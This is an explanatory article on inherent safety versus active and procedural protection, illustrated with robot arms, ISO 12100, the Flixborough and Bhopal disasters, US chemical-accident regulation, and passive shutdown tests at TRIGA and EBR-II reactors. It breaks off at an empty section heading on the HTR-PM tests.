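# Inherent safety through physical limits and active protective layers

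## Removing a hazard and guarding against it

Inherent safety is the idea, from chemical engineering, that the surest way to protect people from a hazard is to have less of it, or none. The usual alternative is to keep the hazard and surround it with protections such as alarms, barriers, automatic shut-offs and rules. Engineers who design chemical plants, nuclear reactors and robots have to decide how much to use each approach, and people who build capable software now face a similar decision.

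Suppose a factory floor has two robot arms. One has motors so weak and parts so light that a person it hits feels a nudge. The other can swing a car door fast enough to kill, so it stands behind a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening to its work area. When someone's arm breaks a beam, a controller stops the robot. On an ordinary day neither robot hurts anyone, but people near the strong arm depend on the beams, wiring, controller and brakes all working within a fraction of a second, and on nobody having switched the curtain off to clear a jam. The weak arm needs none of these protections, but it can't lift a car door. A designer has to decide when that limitation is worth accepting and when a good light curtain is enough.

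### Four kinds of protection

The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010) defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. A hazard is a property of the thing itself, so the strong arm is just as hazardous at night in a locked building, but the risk is close to nil because nobody is there to be hit.

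Risk therefore depends on how often contact happens and how severe the harm is, and the designers of the two robots reduced different parts of it. The light curtain makes contact rare, but the strong arm may still kill someone it reaches. Weak motors make the harm trivial without reducing how often contact happens, which may be several times a day.

Chemical engineers sort protection into four kinds. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, illustrates all four with a rotary lawn mower, where the hazard is a sharp blade turning at high speed.

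Inherent protection removes the hazard, or shrinks it until the consequences are tolerable. A string trimmer cuts grass without any blade. (Hendershot also suggests sheep, and admits that animals bring safety and environmental problems of their own.)

Passive protection leaves the hazard in place and needs no sensor or moving part. Hendershot writes that passive devices "function simply because they exist". The mower's deck, the shell over the blade, is a passive safeguard because it keeps hands and feet away from the blade without slowing it.

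Active protection must detect an unsafe condition and respond to it. A mower's "dead man" switch, for example, disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle. For the two robots, a guard is an active layer that must detect a danger, decide what to do and act in time.

Procedural protection depends on people following rules, training and checklists. For example, someone has to teach operators to wear steel-toed shoes and safety glasses, and the operators have to wear them.

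Hendershot ranks the four in that order, from inherent to procedural, and says that the ranking usually holds, though not always. The ranking depends on how much has to go right for each kind of protection to work. Trevor Kletz, the British chemical engineer who gave inherent safety its name, compares protections against fire in *Inherently Safer Plants*. Water spray is active, so someone or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. If the material can't burn in the first place, safety from fire doesn't depend on either one.

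The boundaries between the kinds aren't sharp. Hendershot's 2004 paper classifies a vessel as passive protection if it can hold 200 pounds per square inch and the reaction inside could reach 120. Writing later for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), he used much the same vessel as an example that people may classify differently, and added that the label doesn't matter if the design is appropriate. For someone designing a reactor, he is surely right. For the two robots, the distinction that matters is between protection that has to act when the danger comes and protection that doesn't, such as a thick steel vessel.

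### Flixborough and the name

People practised inherent safety long before anyone named it. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* gives the example of villagers who built on high ground near a river instead of holding back floods with dikes. But Kletz thought nobody had studied the subject systematically until after the explosion at Flixborough.

The Nypro plant at Flixborough, in the north of Lincolnshire, England, oxidised cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, as a step towards making nylon. In March 1974 staff found a crack in one of the plant's six reactors, removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. The only record of the pipe's design was a chalk drawing on the workshop floor, according to Edwards (2014) in *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*. On the afternoon of Saturday 1 June the pipe ruptured, and the escaping cyclohexane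 formed a cloud and exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and injured 36 on site, according to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator. The toll would have been higher on a weekday, with people in the main office block. Figures for the amount of cyclohexane released vary widely. Edwards gives 40 tons, while Jenson, Lawford and colleagues, in *Safety under scrutiny*, give 10 to 15 tonnes.

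This was a failure of procedure. Murphy and Ackroyd, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, have no doubt that the poor engineering of the bypass was the principal cause. Kletz, then a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, contributed to a government enquiry into the wider implications and asked why there was so much cyclohexane to escape.

The plant held a large stock of cyclohexane because the process was inefficient. Edwards reports that even at 155 °C and ten atmospheres, each pass through the reactors converted only 6 percent of it, and the rest went round again. At that rate an average molecule made about seventeen trips (1 divided by 0.06) before it reacted. Kletz called the wasted trips "free rides". Most of the liquid was therefore not reacting, and it was hot enough to turn to vapour and spray as soon as it leaked. A more efficient reaction would have needed less of it. Focusing on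 the stock rather than the pipe has a practical advantage, because an engineer who cuts the stock doesn't need to foresee which pipe will fail, or why.

Kletz recalled to Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, that most plant designers of the time were confident they could control hazards and had given little thought to how much material their plants held. He argued for holding less in a lecture at Widnes on 14 December 1977, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". Writers often date the lecture to 1978, the year it appeared in print. He first called the approach "intrinsically safer", then changed the name to "inherently safer" because "intrinsically safe" already described certain types of electrical equipment. Murphy and Ackroyd quote his definition, "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment". Kletz later divided the idea into separate principles for plant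 designers.

### The three steps of ISO 12100

Machine designers use nearly the same ranking as chemical engineers, but with three steps instead of four kinds of measure. Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), which reproduces ISO 12100 word for word, sets out the sequence. The designer begins with inherently safe design, changing the machine itself to remove a hazard or reduce its risk. Where that isn't practicable or doesn't go far enough, the designer adds safeguards such as covers, interlocks and light curtains. The designer then provides warnings and instructions about any remaining risk, but these may not replace either of the earlier steps.

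In the design step, a designer can widen the gap between two moving parts until a hand fits in it safely, or narrow it until no hand can get in, so that there is no crushing point left to cover. The standard starts with design because experience shows that measures built into a machine's design are likely to stay effective, whereas even well-designed safeguards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions.

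ISO 12100 and chemical engineers use different terms for protection. In the standard, a "guard" is a physical barrier, such as a fixed cover, which a chemical engineer would call passive. A light curtain is a "protective device". Both belong to the safeguarding step, so the standard doesn't distinguish there between protection that has to act and protection that doesn't. The design step is also broad. It includes the control system, which designers are to arrange so that it keeps range, speed and acceleration within safe values. A speed limit of that kind depends on the controller, unlike a physical bound, which is set by the hardware and holds whatever the software commands. A robot whose motor can't turn any faster is therefore better protected than one whose speed is limited only by its program.

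Two-hand controls on a punch press can sensibly be classified in two ways. Warnings had failed to prevent the loss of thousands of fingers and hands in American workplaces in the early twentieth century, and the Ford Motor Company designed presses that a worker could start only by pressing two buttons, one with each hand. AIChE (2014) describes this as a change from "don't" to "can't" that makes the accident impossible. ISO lists two-hand controls among the protective devices and notes that they protect only the person who presses the buttons. ISO's classification is better because the press still closes with the same force, a colleague's hand can still be inside it, and the operator's protection depends on two switches and their wiring.

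The 2010 text is under revision. *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German standards institute DIN's listing of a new draft, gives 14 September 2026 as the deadline for public comments.

### Kinetic energy and the safe state

Among the design measures in ISO 12100 are limits on the force that drives a moving part, and on the part's mass or speed and therefore its kinetic energy. Kinetic energy is the energy that a thing has because it is moving:

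E = ½mv²

With the mass m in kilograms and the speed v in metres per second, E is in joules. A 10-kilogram arm moving at 1 metre per second carries 5 joules, about as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar that has fallen half a metre. Doubling the arm's mass raises its energy to 10 joules. Doubling its speed instead raises it to 20 joules, about as much as the same bag after a two-metre fall. Because speed is squared, halving a machine's speed reduces its energy more than halving its mass does.

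In a collision, some of this energy bends the machine, some pushes the person away, and some may damage tissue. If the motor stops driving at the moment of contact, the person can't absorb more energy than the arm was carrying, so capping the arm's mass and speed also caps the energy it can deliver. A motor that keeps pushing adds more energy, which is why the standard lists force separately. Robots also have specific limits based on how much force a body can withstand. Kinetic energy also matters for a guard, because the brakes have to remove all of it before the arm reaches the person. With the same braking force, an arm moving twice as fast needs four times the distance to stop.

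A guard's job is to put the machine into a safe state, a condition in which it won't hurt anyone, and most guards do this by stopping the machine. For a lawn mower or a welding robot, the safe state is standing still with the power off. Under ISO 12100, designers make a mechanism start when voltage or fluid pressure is applied and stop when it is removed, so a cut cable or a blown fuse has the same effect as a stop command.

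However, cutting the power does not always make a machine safe. If a crane is holding a load, ISO 12100 requires something to retain it after a power failure until people can lower it safely. Devices that protect people only while running, such as cooling, clamps or a vehicle's power steering, have to keep working through the failure. According to Hendershot, emergency action may also return a chemical process to its normal operating conditions instead of shutting it down. The harder it is to reach a safe state, the more a guard has to do correctly after detecting the danger. A bound on a machine's mass and speed does not depend on reaching a safe state, because it limits how hard the machine can hit someone whatever the machine is doing.

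### Safer with respect to what?

Hendershot insists that a design can be inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, not inherently safe in general. He illustrates this with the history of refrigerants. Early refrigeration systems used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable; light hydrocarbons, which are flammable; or sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive. In the 1930s manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons to eliminate these hazards. Industry began to phase them out after learning that they could damage the environment. Some newer home refrigerators again use a flammable hydrocarbon, isobutane, but as little as 120 grams of it.

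Removing a hazard from one site can move part of the risk to another. A water treatment works that replaces chlorine with bleach faces less danger from a leak, but AIChE points out that the factory making the bleach may need more chlorine than before.

Guards can also create hazards. An air bag uses sensors to detect a crash and logic to fire the bag. Early air bags sometimes seriously injured or killed small people, usually women and children, in mild collisions that would not otherwise have hurt them badly. Manufacturers responded with bags that inflate less violently. Hendershot suggests that this might count as inherently safer design of the guard itself.

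Removing some hazards would also mean losing the product. Petrol, for example, is useful because it burns. Edwards accepts that it may be impossible to make a refinery inherently safe, but argues that it is often possible to make one inherently safer. In 1978, Kletz believed that good design and operation could control large stocks of dangerous material where they were essential, and he did not propose banning plants that held them. He asked only that designers make a low stock one of their aims, since in the past they had accepted whatever quantity the process called for.

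As with petrol, the property that makes a strong robot hazardous is also the reason for buying it. A weak robot is inherently safer than a strong one with respect to blows and crushing, but not necessarily other injuries. If its gripper holds a scalpel, its weak motors don't protect anyone from being cut, because a sharp enough edge needs hardly any force.

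## Kletz's principles in chemical plants

By 1991 Kletz had divided inherent safety into intensification, substitution, attenuation, limitation of effects, and elimination of unnecessary equipment and operations. Many engineers now use four headings from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify. Limitation of effects mostly falls under "moderate". The names overlap, so it's more useful to ask what each principle physically changes.

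### What each principle changes

Intensification, now usually called "minimise", reduces the mass of dangerous material in the plant at any moment. Kletz thought reactors offered the most scope, because many reactions are slow and the liquid has to sit in a large vessel until they finish. Better mixing sometimes speeds them up. Where it doesn't, a long thin tube may replace the vessel, with the liquid reacting as it flows through. In theory, 20,000 tonnes a year can pass through a tube 5 centimetres wide. A metre of that tube holds about 2 litres, and the narrow bore limits how fast the liquid can leak.

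Substitution changes the material itself, and with it properties such as toxicity and flammability. Manufacturers once made acrylonitrile, an ingredient of synthetic fibres and plastics, from acetylene, which can explode, and hydrogen cyanide, a fast-acting poison. The newer process starts from propylene, ammonia and air, so the plant no longer needs hydrogen cyanide as a raw material. Some hazards remain, because propylene burns, ammonia is toxic, and the reaction still produces some hydrogen cyanide as a by-product. Kletz gives a clearer example from helium purification. Operators removed impurities by passing the gas over very cold carbon, which could explode if the impurities included too much oxygen. Silica gel removes impurities less efficiently, but it can't burn.

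Attenuation, now called "moderate", keeps the hazardous material but uses it at a safer temperature, pressure or concentration, or in a less dangerous form. AIChE counts Alfred Nobel's 1867 dynamite as an early example because he made nitroglycerine safer to handle by absorbing it in an inert carrier.

Limitation of effects means capping the energy available to do damage, or putting distance between that energy and people. Steam can't heat a vessel's contents above its own temperature, so a designer can build the vessel to withstand the pressure at that temperature instead of relying on a sensor to cut off the heat. A reaction that produces its own heat can still go higher. The stronger vessel needs thicker walls, and Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, accepts that this may cost too much for large storage vessels. Similarly, a pump that can't produce more pressure than the pipework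 can withstand won't burst it, whatever an operator or controller does. A weak motor limits the force of a robot arm in the same way.

Distance protects people without reducing the hazard itself. At Flixborough, most of the people killed had been in the control room. One refinery in AIChE's collection moved its control building and offices to a remote location and bought land around the site as a buffer.

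Simplification reduces the number of ways in which people and equipment can go wrong, but it doesn't change any physical quantity. At one plant, workers had put important relief valves back the wrong way round after testing, because the inlet and outlet flanges were identical. The plant changed the flanges so that the valves would fit only one way. This was a sensible repair, but the equipment they protected was as dangerous as before. Simplification mostly makes guards and procedures more dependable, so it is a weaker example of inherent safety than the other principles.

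### Bhopal

Methyl isocyanate (MIC) is a toxic liquid that boils at 39 °C, gives off a vapour heavier than air, and reacts with water to produce heat. From 1980 Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made MIC at Bhopal as an intermediate in pesticide production. The disaster there is part of the background to *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience*, published in 2012 by the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences.

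At about 11 p.m. on 2 December 1984 an operator noticed a small leak and rising pressure in a storage tank. Water had got in and was reacting with the MIC. As the tank warmed, the MIC also began to react with itself, which added more heat. Shortly after midnight a safety valve opened, and more than 40 tons of vapour escaped over a city where many people were asleep. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the release reportedly killed close to 3,800 residents immediately, and estimates of those who suffered serious illness, disability or early death run as high as 200,000.

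Four systems should have slowed the reaction or dealt with the vapour.

| Guard | Purpose | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the tank at or below 0 °C, so that reactions stayed slow | Moved to another part of the plant |
| Scrubber | Neutralise vapour with caustic liquid | Not running, though warm caustic the next morning suggested that some vapour had reacted |
| Flare tower | Destroy vapour that passed the scrubber | Out of service because of pipe corrosion |
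| Water curtain | React with gas that had already escaped | Corroded, and too small for a release of this size |

The Center for Chemical Process Safety lists refrigeration as a way to moderate a hazard. At Bhopal, however, this protection depended on a machine that the plant could take away and use elsewhere. Diluting a chemical provides protection that is harder to remove.

The four breakdowns that night had common causes. Investigators blamed poor maintenance, reduced staffing, high turnover and managers who were slow to act on inspection findings. The National Academy of Sciences warns that safety calculations often treat protective systems as independent, when a single bad maintenance worker or lax manager can disable several of them. Engineers who make this mistake underestimate the chance of an accident and therefore undervalue designs that would reduce its consequences.

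Kletz pointed out that storing MIC in a tank was convenient but not essential. The plant wasn't making MIC that night. If it had made the chemical only as fast as the next stage could use it, there would have been little or none on the site to escape.

On a working day there would have been some in the pipes. The amount depends on how fast the plant uses the chemical and how long it spends in transit:

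mass in the pipes = rate of use × time between production and use

Figures from Union Carbide's sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, allow a rough estimate of how much MIC the pipes would hold if it were used soon after it was made. The National Research Council reports that the plant kept up to 200,000 pounds of MIC, about ten days' normal production, which is about 20,000 pounds a day or 14 pounds a minute. With ten minutes between production and use, the pipes would hold about 140 pounds (64 kilograms). The release at Bhopal was 80,000 pounds or more, nearly 600 times as much. The ten minutes is an assumption and Bhopal's production rate was surely different, but even a full hour gives only about 830 pounds, or 1 percent of the release.

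A leak from the pipes could still continue as long as the process kept running, so someone would have to notice it and shut the plant down. But at Institute's normal rate, the leak would take four days to release as much as Bhopal lost in one night.

DuPont soon showed that a factory could use MIC without storing it. It had been buying MIC from Institute, and when Union Carbide halted production after the disaster, DuPont developed its own process. Its plant at La Porte, Texas, makes MIC as a gas and feeds it almost immediately into the pesticide reaction.

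Until 1978, the Institute plant had also made carbaryl, one of its main pesticides, without MIC. The old process combined phosgene with naphthol and then added methylamine. The new one combined phosgene with methylamine first, which produced MIC, and then added the naphthol. Both used phosgene, a very toxic gas, so the old process was also hazardous. Union Carbide abandoned the old process because it was corrosive, wasteful and less efficient. The change raised the yield from 86 to 92 percent.

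### The sister plant after 1984

Kletz reported that many companies drastically reduced their stocks of MIC and other dangerous intermediates after Bhopal. According to Ellis, Union Carbide decided to reduce and eliminate intermediate storage of toxic material at similar plants worldwide. Events at Institute were less straightforward.

Union Carbide closed the MIC unit for several months and installed $5 million worth of safety equipment, then sold the plant in 1986. In the early 1990s the new owner, Rhône-Poulenc, calculated a worst case in which one underground tank lost 253,600 pounds of MIC, about three times the release at Bhopal. Life-threatening concentrations could have reached 9 miles. In 1993 Rhône-Poulenc cut the plant's capacity to make MIC by more than 80 percent, largely because DuPont and other customers no longer wanted the chemical. In 2008, when Bayer owned it, the plant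 still stored up to 200,000 pounds. This stock let the pesticide units run at different rates without the MIC unit having to stop and start with them.

On 28 August 2008 operators were restarting one of those units. They bypassed safety devices that should have kept a reactive pesticide out of a vessel until the solvent inside was deep and hot enough. The vessel exploded and killed two workers. A tank holding 6.8 tons of MIC stood about 70 feet away, behind a steel blast mat. The mat and the tank escaped serious damage, but the US Chemical Safety Board concluded that the vessel could have torn open the tank or its vent pipe if it had flown that way. The air monitors meant to detect an MIC leak had been out of order since May.

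A year later Bayer announced that it would cut MIC storage by 80 percent. In 2011 residents sued to stop it from restarting production. The court appointed Sam Mannan, a chemical engineer, who examined two possible releases and judged the risk very low. Bayer gave up the restart anyway, because the delay had made it miss the growing season. Mannan may well have been right about the probability, but the residents had reason to object either way, because the plant's worst accident could reach them and only a smaller stock would change that.

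### Transferred risks and costs

Storing less of a chemical can mean more deliveries. A plant with a smaller tank may have to switch from rail tank cars to lorries, which hold roughly a tenth as much. The extra journeys pass through places with no leak detectors, where the fire crew may know little about the chemical. This is a serious objection to reducing stocks of material that a plant buys in, and the designer has to compare the risk along the whole route with the risk at the tank. The objection applies much less to a stock like the one at Bhopal, because a plant that makes its own intermediate doesn't need extra deliveries when it stores less. AIChE also suggests buying a hazardous intermediate instead of making it, but this can add deliveries, since someone else must then make the material and ship it.

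Substitutes can bring new hazards, as refrigerants did. Bayer told the National Academy of Sciences that it had identified 29 ways to make methyl isocyanate (MIC) and had evaluated four alternatives to its own process in detail. One of them, the cyanate process, produces about 1.5 kilograms of solid waste for each kilogram of MIC. DuPont's process gives a less pure product, which mattered for making aldicarb, a highly toxic pesticide that Bayer coated onto granules of gypsum. Impurities could make the granules clump and shed more dust for people to breathe. Bayer's existing process exposed neighbours to more risk because of the stored MIC, but it produced less wastewater than the others.

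No process was best on every count, so the academy's committee suggested borrowing a method from decision theory. In its simplest form, analysts score each option on everything that matters, such as public risk, worker exposure, waste and cost. They multiply each score u by a weight w for its importance, and add the results:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

Scoring the processes makes the trade-offs visible, but someone still has to choose the weights. A company and its neighbours could agree on every score and still prefer different processes because they weight the scores differently. Even so, a gas cloud that can reach 9 miles is a larger hazard than dust in a packing shed, and ventilation or masks can help protect workers from the dust.

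When the product is hazardous, as petrol is, the equipment can still be made safer. In 2012 a carbon steel pipe at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, corroded and ruptured. The vapour cloud covered 19 people, who narrowly escaped before it ignited. Ellis reports that Chevron knew about this type of corrosion and the need for better materials, but the team reviewing the plant's hazards hadn't recognised the danger. A corrosion-resistant steel would have made the leak less likely without relying on an added sensor or valve, though the contents would have been just as flammable.

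Old plants are expensive to change. The academy's committee found that a full analysis of one alternative process typically costs several million dollars, before any construction. The modifications at Institute in 1993 cost $50 million. Defenders of inherently safer design reply that companies can make cheaper improvements to existing plants, and AIChE gives plenty of examples. Stainless steel pipes, for instance, may cost less than painted carbon steel over their lifetime. But most of these examples don't change the basic chemistry, and the objection is strongest for changes of that kind. The best time to ask whether a process needs a dangerous intermediate is before the plant is built.

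### Slow adoption

Companies have also passed over designs that would save money, so cost can't fully explain slow adoption. Kletz's example was Higee, a compact rotating machine that can replace a distillation column. It could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment, but in 1991 very few were in use, even at the company that invented it. Operating managers doubted that rotating equipment would be reliable. For a project engineer, the saving was a small part of the total budget, while an unexpected problem could delay the whole plant. Kletz wanted companies to cover that risk centrally, but many had reorganised around separate businesses and might no longer have a department that could do so.

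Better methods of assessment haven't solved the problem either. The National Academy of Sciences listed more than thirty papers from 2002 to 2010 on ways to measure or compare inherent safety, but found that industry made little use of the methods. In 2014, Ellis found that design teams still hadn't accepted structured reviews of inherent safety as they had conventional hazard studies.

### Regulation

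Regulators have usually required companies to consider inherently safer designs but left the choice to them. Under European guidance on the Seveso Directive, the EU law on major chemical hazards, operators should consider inherent safety first where feasible. In the United States, New Jersey and Contra Costa County, California, require reviews at plants that handle certain hazardous substances. Both rules were still in place when AIChE surveyed the subject in 2023.

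Federal policy has changed repeatedly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program, which covers plants holding more than a threshold quantity of listed toxic or flammable substances. When the EPA wrote the program's rules in 1996, some commenters asked it to make companies look for inherently safer technology. The agency declined because, it said, hazard review teams already suggested such changes without being told to. But after the Richmond refinery fire, the Chemical Safety Board couldn't find any documented, thorough analysis of the inherently safer options there, which is a reason to doubt the EPA's claim.

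The EPA added new accident prevention requirements in 2017, repealed several of the main ones in 2019, and restored and expanded many of them in 2024. Under the 2024 rule, refineries and chemical manufacturers with processes in the programme's strictest tier, Program 3, must analyse safer technologies and alternatives, and some must also put safeguards in place. In March 2025 the EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule, and on 24 February 2026 it published a proposal to cut it back.

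Mills and Brogdon (2026) explain in *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* that the EPA's proposal would require only new Program 3 processes to be evaluated for safer technology. Existing refineries and chemical plants would no longer have to assess whether safer options were practicable, or adopt any. Exempting them makes some sense given the cost of changing old plants, but these are the plants that already hold large stocks of hazardous chemicals. The public comment period closed on 10 April 2026.

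Lawsuits have followed each change. Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* describes the challenge that Oklahoma and others brought against the 2024 rule. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) reports that most of the cases are pending but dormant, and the firm expects the next final rule to be challenged in court too.

The EPA made the proposal partly because it lacks specific data showing that the 2024 requirements have reduced accidental releases. But companies don't have to comply with the safer-technology provisions until May 2027, so there has been little opportunity to collect any. Darya Minovi opposes the proposal in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Weakens Safeguards, Putting Millions of People at Risk* (2026), pointing to the serious chemical accidents that continue to happen across the country. Those accidents show a problem, but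 they don't show how many of them a compulsory analysis would have prevented.

New Jersey and Contra Costa County, where reviews have been compulsory for years, are more promising places to look for an effect. Accident counts may not reveal one even there, because catastrophic releases are so rare that a clear trend could take decades to appear in a single county. The quantity of dangerous material on each site would be a quicker measure, since a company that replaces a full tank with a few hundred pounds in pipes immediately reduces its worst possible release.

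## Reactors that shut down without a protective system

Nuclear engineers have tested inherent safety more directly than chemical companies can, since a company can't release a tank's contents over a town to find out whether a smaller tank is safer. At a few reactors, engineers have cut power to the cooling pumps, disabled the automatic shutdown that would normally follow, and recorded what happened.

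In a reactor, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Power holds steady when each split leads, on average, to one more. Reactivity measures the departure from that balance. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Operators adjust reactivity with control rods, most of which absorb neutrons. The usual protective system uses instruments to detect a fault and trigger the rapid insertion of the rods, an emergency shutdown called a scram.

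### Temperature feedback in a TRIGA

General Atomics developed the TRIGA, a small research reactor, in the 1950s, and about sixty went into operation worldwide. Its fuel is uranium mixed with zirconium hydride, a solid that contains hydrogen. Collisions with hydrogen slow neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much better than fast ones at splitting uranium-235.

*TRIGA Reactor Characteristics*, an International Atomic Energy Agency training text, explains what happens when the power rises. The fuel heats up and its hydrogen atoms vibrate more strongly, so a neutron that hits one is more likely to gain speed. Faster neutrons travel further before anything absorbs them, and more of them escape into the surrounding water or metal. Uranium-238, which makes up most of the uranium but contributes little to the chain reaction, also absorbs more neutrons as it warms. With fewer neutrons left to split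 nuclei, the power falls. Because the hydrogen is inside the fuel and heats up with it, the effect doesn't have to wait for heat to reach the water.

If something adds reactivity r, and each degree of warming changes reactivity by a (a negative number), the fuel has to warm until the two cancel:

temperature rise ≈ r / |a|

The IAEA gives the temperature coefficient of reactivity, a, as −0.0001 per °C for a typical TRIGA. Adding a reactivity of 0.007 therefore warms the fuel by about 70 °C.

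TRIGA operators add reactivity suddenly to produce short bursts of neutrons for experiments. They use compressed air to fire a control rod out of the core in a fraction of a second. About 0.7 percent of the neutrons in a TRIGA emerge late, and reactor engineers call a reactivity of that size one dollar. The chain reaction can't grow without the late neutrons unless reactivity exceeds one dollar, so power rises fairly slowly below that level and multiplies within milliseconds above it.

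In a pulse recorded in January 2003, operators added 1.994 dollars. The late neutrons hardly matter in so short a burst, so only the excess over one dollar counts:

r = 0.994 × 0.0070 ≈ 0.007

This again gives a rise of about 70 °C, at which point the power peaks. The fuel keeps heating as the power falls, and in the standard model, the final rise is about twice as much, or 140 °C on average across the core. The power reached 523 megawatts, some two thousand times the steady output of a typical small TRIGA, and stayed above half that peak for only 22 milliseconds. The highest recorded fuel temperature was 259 °C, above the average because the middle of the core produces more than its share of the power. A scram followed a few seconds later, but only to cut off the low tail of the pulse for convenience.

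The IAEA reports that standard TRIGA fuel withstands repeated pulses of 4 dollars of reactivity. Other fuels have tolerated much less. In tests in Idaho on plates of aluminium and uranium, 2.40 dollars damaged the plates and 3.60 dollars violently destroyed the core. Water-cooled reactors can also lose reactivity when the water boils, but Stone, Sleeper and colleagues (1959), in *Transient Behavior of TRIGA, a Zirconium-Hydride, Water-Moderated Reactor*, detected no boiling in pulses of up to 250 megawatts, so the warming of the fuel was enough to limit them.

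However, the formula sets no upper limit on temperature, because doubling r doubles the temperature rise. *Maximum Reactivity Insertion*, a safety analysis from the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calculates how much added reactivity one core could withstand. It assumes that the fuel starts at 200 °C and that the hottest point warms 3.69 times as much as the average, and it uses the weakest feedback it finds for fuel at that starting temperature. Under these assumptions, suddenly adding 1.90 dollars of reactivity heats the hottest point to 1,098 °C, just under the safety limit of 1,100 °C. The real margin is wider because the feedback strengthens as this fuel heats up, which the analysis ignores.

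The protection also depends on how much reactivity anyone can add. *Fuel Elements for Pulsed TRIGA® Research Reactors* (Simnad, Foushee and West, 1976) describes the original aim as a fuel that would survive the sudden insertion of all the spare reactivity in the core. Keeping spare reactivity small is much like keeping a small stock of a toxic chemical. If the owner loads more fuel to get more power, the feedback still works, but the worst possible pulse is larger.

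### The EBR-II tests of April 1986

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho produced about 60 megawatts of heat and 20 of electricity. It had metal fuel, and its core and main pumps sat in a large tank of liquid sodium, the coolant. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) reports that one objection to inherent safety had been that nobody could prove it by test without risking serious damage to the reactor. The team worked up to the full test gradually, starting at 17 percent power in May 1985 and comparing the measured temperatures with their predictions before each harder step.

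On 3 April 1986, with the reactor at full power, the test team at EBR-II bypassed the scrams that respond to a loss of coolant flow and cut the power to the main pumps. The pumps took about 95 seconds to stop. As the flow fell, the sodium in the core grew hotter and the metal around it expanded, which let more neutrons escape and reduced the power. Chang, Mohr and colleagues report in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II* that core temperatures peaked after about 90 seconds and then fell well below the peak. The sodium kept circulating because hot sodium rises and cooler sodium sinks, with some help from a small battery-powered pump. The test lasted 15 minutes, and Sumner and Wei (2012) record in *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests* that no operator or automatic system intervened until the scram that ended it.

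Planchon and colleagues had predicted that the metal casing of the hottest fuel might reach 802 °C, allowing for uncertainty. They didn't measure that temperature directly, but the coolant temperatures they measured agreed well with the predictions. Neither the core nor the plant was damaged.

The second test, on the same day and again from full power, stopped the reactor from getting rid of its heat. The team kept the main pumps running but stopped the separate sodium loop that carried heat to the steam generators. The sodium entering the core grew warmer, and the power fell towards zero as that sodium approached 45 °C above its starting temperature. The sodium leaving the core, normally at about 473 °C, never became hotter than it had been at the start.

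The same formula predicts this result quite well. Chang and colleagues put the reactivity needed to take EBR-II from zero to full power at 0.275 dollars. As the power falls, the fuel cools and returns that reactivity, which the warmer sodium has to cancel. Each degree of sodium warming removes about 0.007 dollars, so the temperature rise should be 0.275 / 0.007, or about 39 °C.

These results are impressive, but they depended on several conditions. In the first test, the team kept a backup scram that would have triggered if the core had become too hot. It never triggered, so its presence doesn't weaken the evidence that the feedback worked.

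The slow stop of the pumps matters more. Feedback shut the reactor down, but the peak temperature depended on how long the pumps took to stop. Engineers had rebuilt the pump controls to draw on the energy stored in the spinning motors and generators. For another full-power test, in which the pumps took 300 seconds to stop, the predicted peak was only 672 °C. The team calculated that if both pumps had stopped quickly at high power, the reactor would have needed a scram to stay within its temperature limits.

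Planchon and colleagues found that a control rod moving the wrong way also "could easily overpower the reactivity feedbacks", so they cut the power to the rod motors before the tests. Chang and colleagues proposed designing reactors with less reactivity in the rods, the same kind of limit that protects a TRIGA.

The same feedback raises the power when the sodium cools. Chang and colleagues examined possible controller failures and found that the worst made the secondary loop run too fast and overcool the reactor. At low power and flow, temperatures could become too high if an automatic trip also failed.

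The response also depends on the type of fuel. EBR-II's metal fuel conducted heat well, so it was not much hotter than the sodium around it. Uranium oxide conducts heat poorly and runs much hotter. When the power falls, oxide fuel cools a long way, which adds a lot of reactivity, so the coolant has to get hotter to keep the power down. Planchon and colleagues expected oxide-fuelled cores to respond much less favourably to both faults.

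### Decay heat

Feedback can stop the chain reaction, but the fission fragments already produced keep decaying and giving off heat whatever the temperature. For a 1984 test at EBR-II in which the control rods did go in, Sumner and Wei calculate 3.36 megawatts of decay heat at shutdown, about 6 percent of the total power. After 15 minutes it was still 0.63 megawatts, or about 1 percent.

EBR-II's tank held about 340 cubic metres of sodium, enough that 0.63 megawatts of heat would warm it by only about 6 °C an hour. This gives operators plenty of time, but the heat must still leave the tank eventually.

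Air alone may be enough to cool a small reactor that loses its water. If a TRIGA's pool drains, the IAEA expects air to cool standard fuel safely as long as no fuel element has been producing more than 21 kilowatts. The hottest element in a typical 250-kilowatt TRIGA produces less than 7 kilowatts. But the IAEA says owners of more powerful TRIGAs must consider whether they need an emergency cooling system.

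### The HTR-PM tests of 2023

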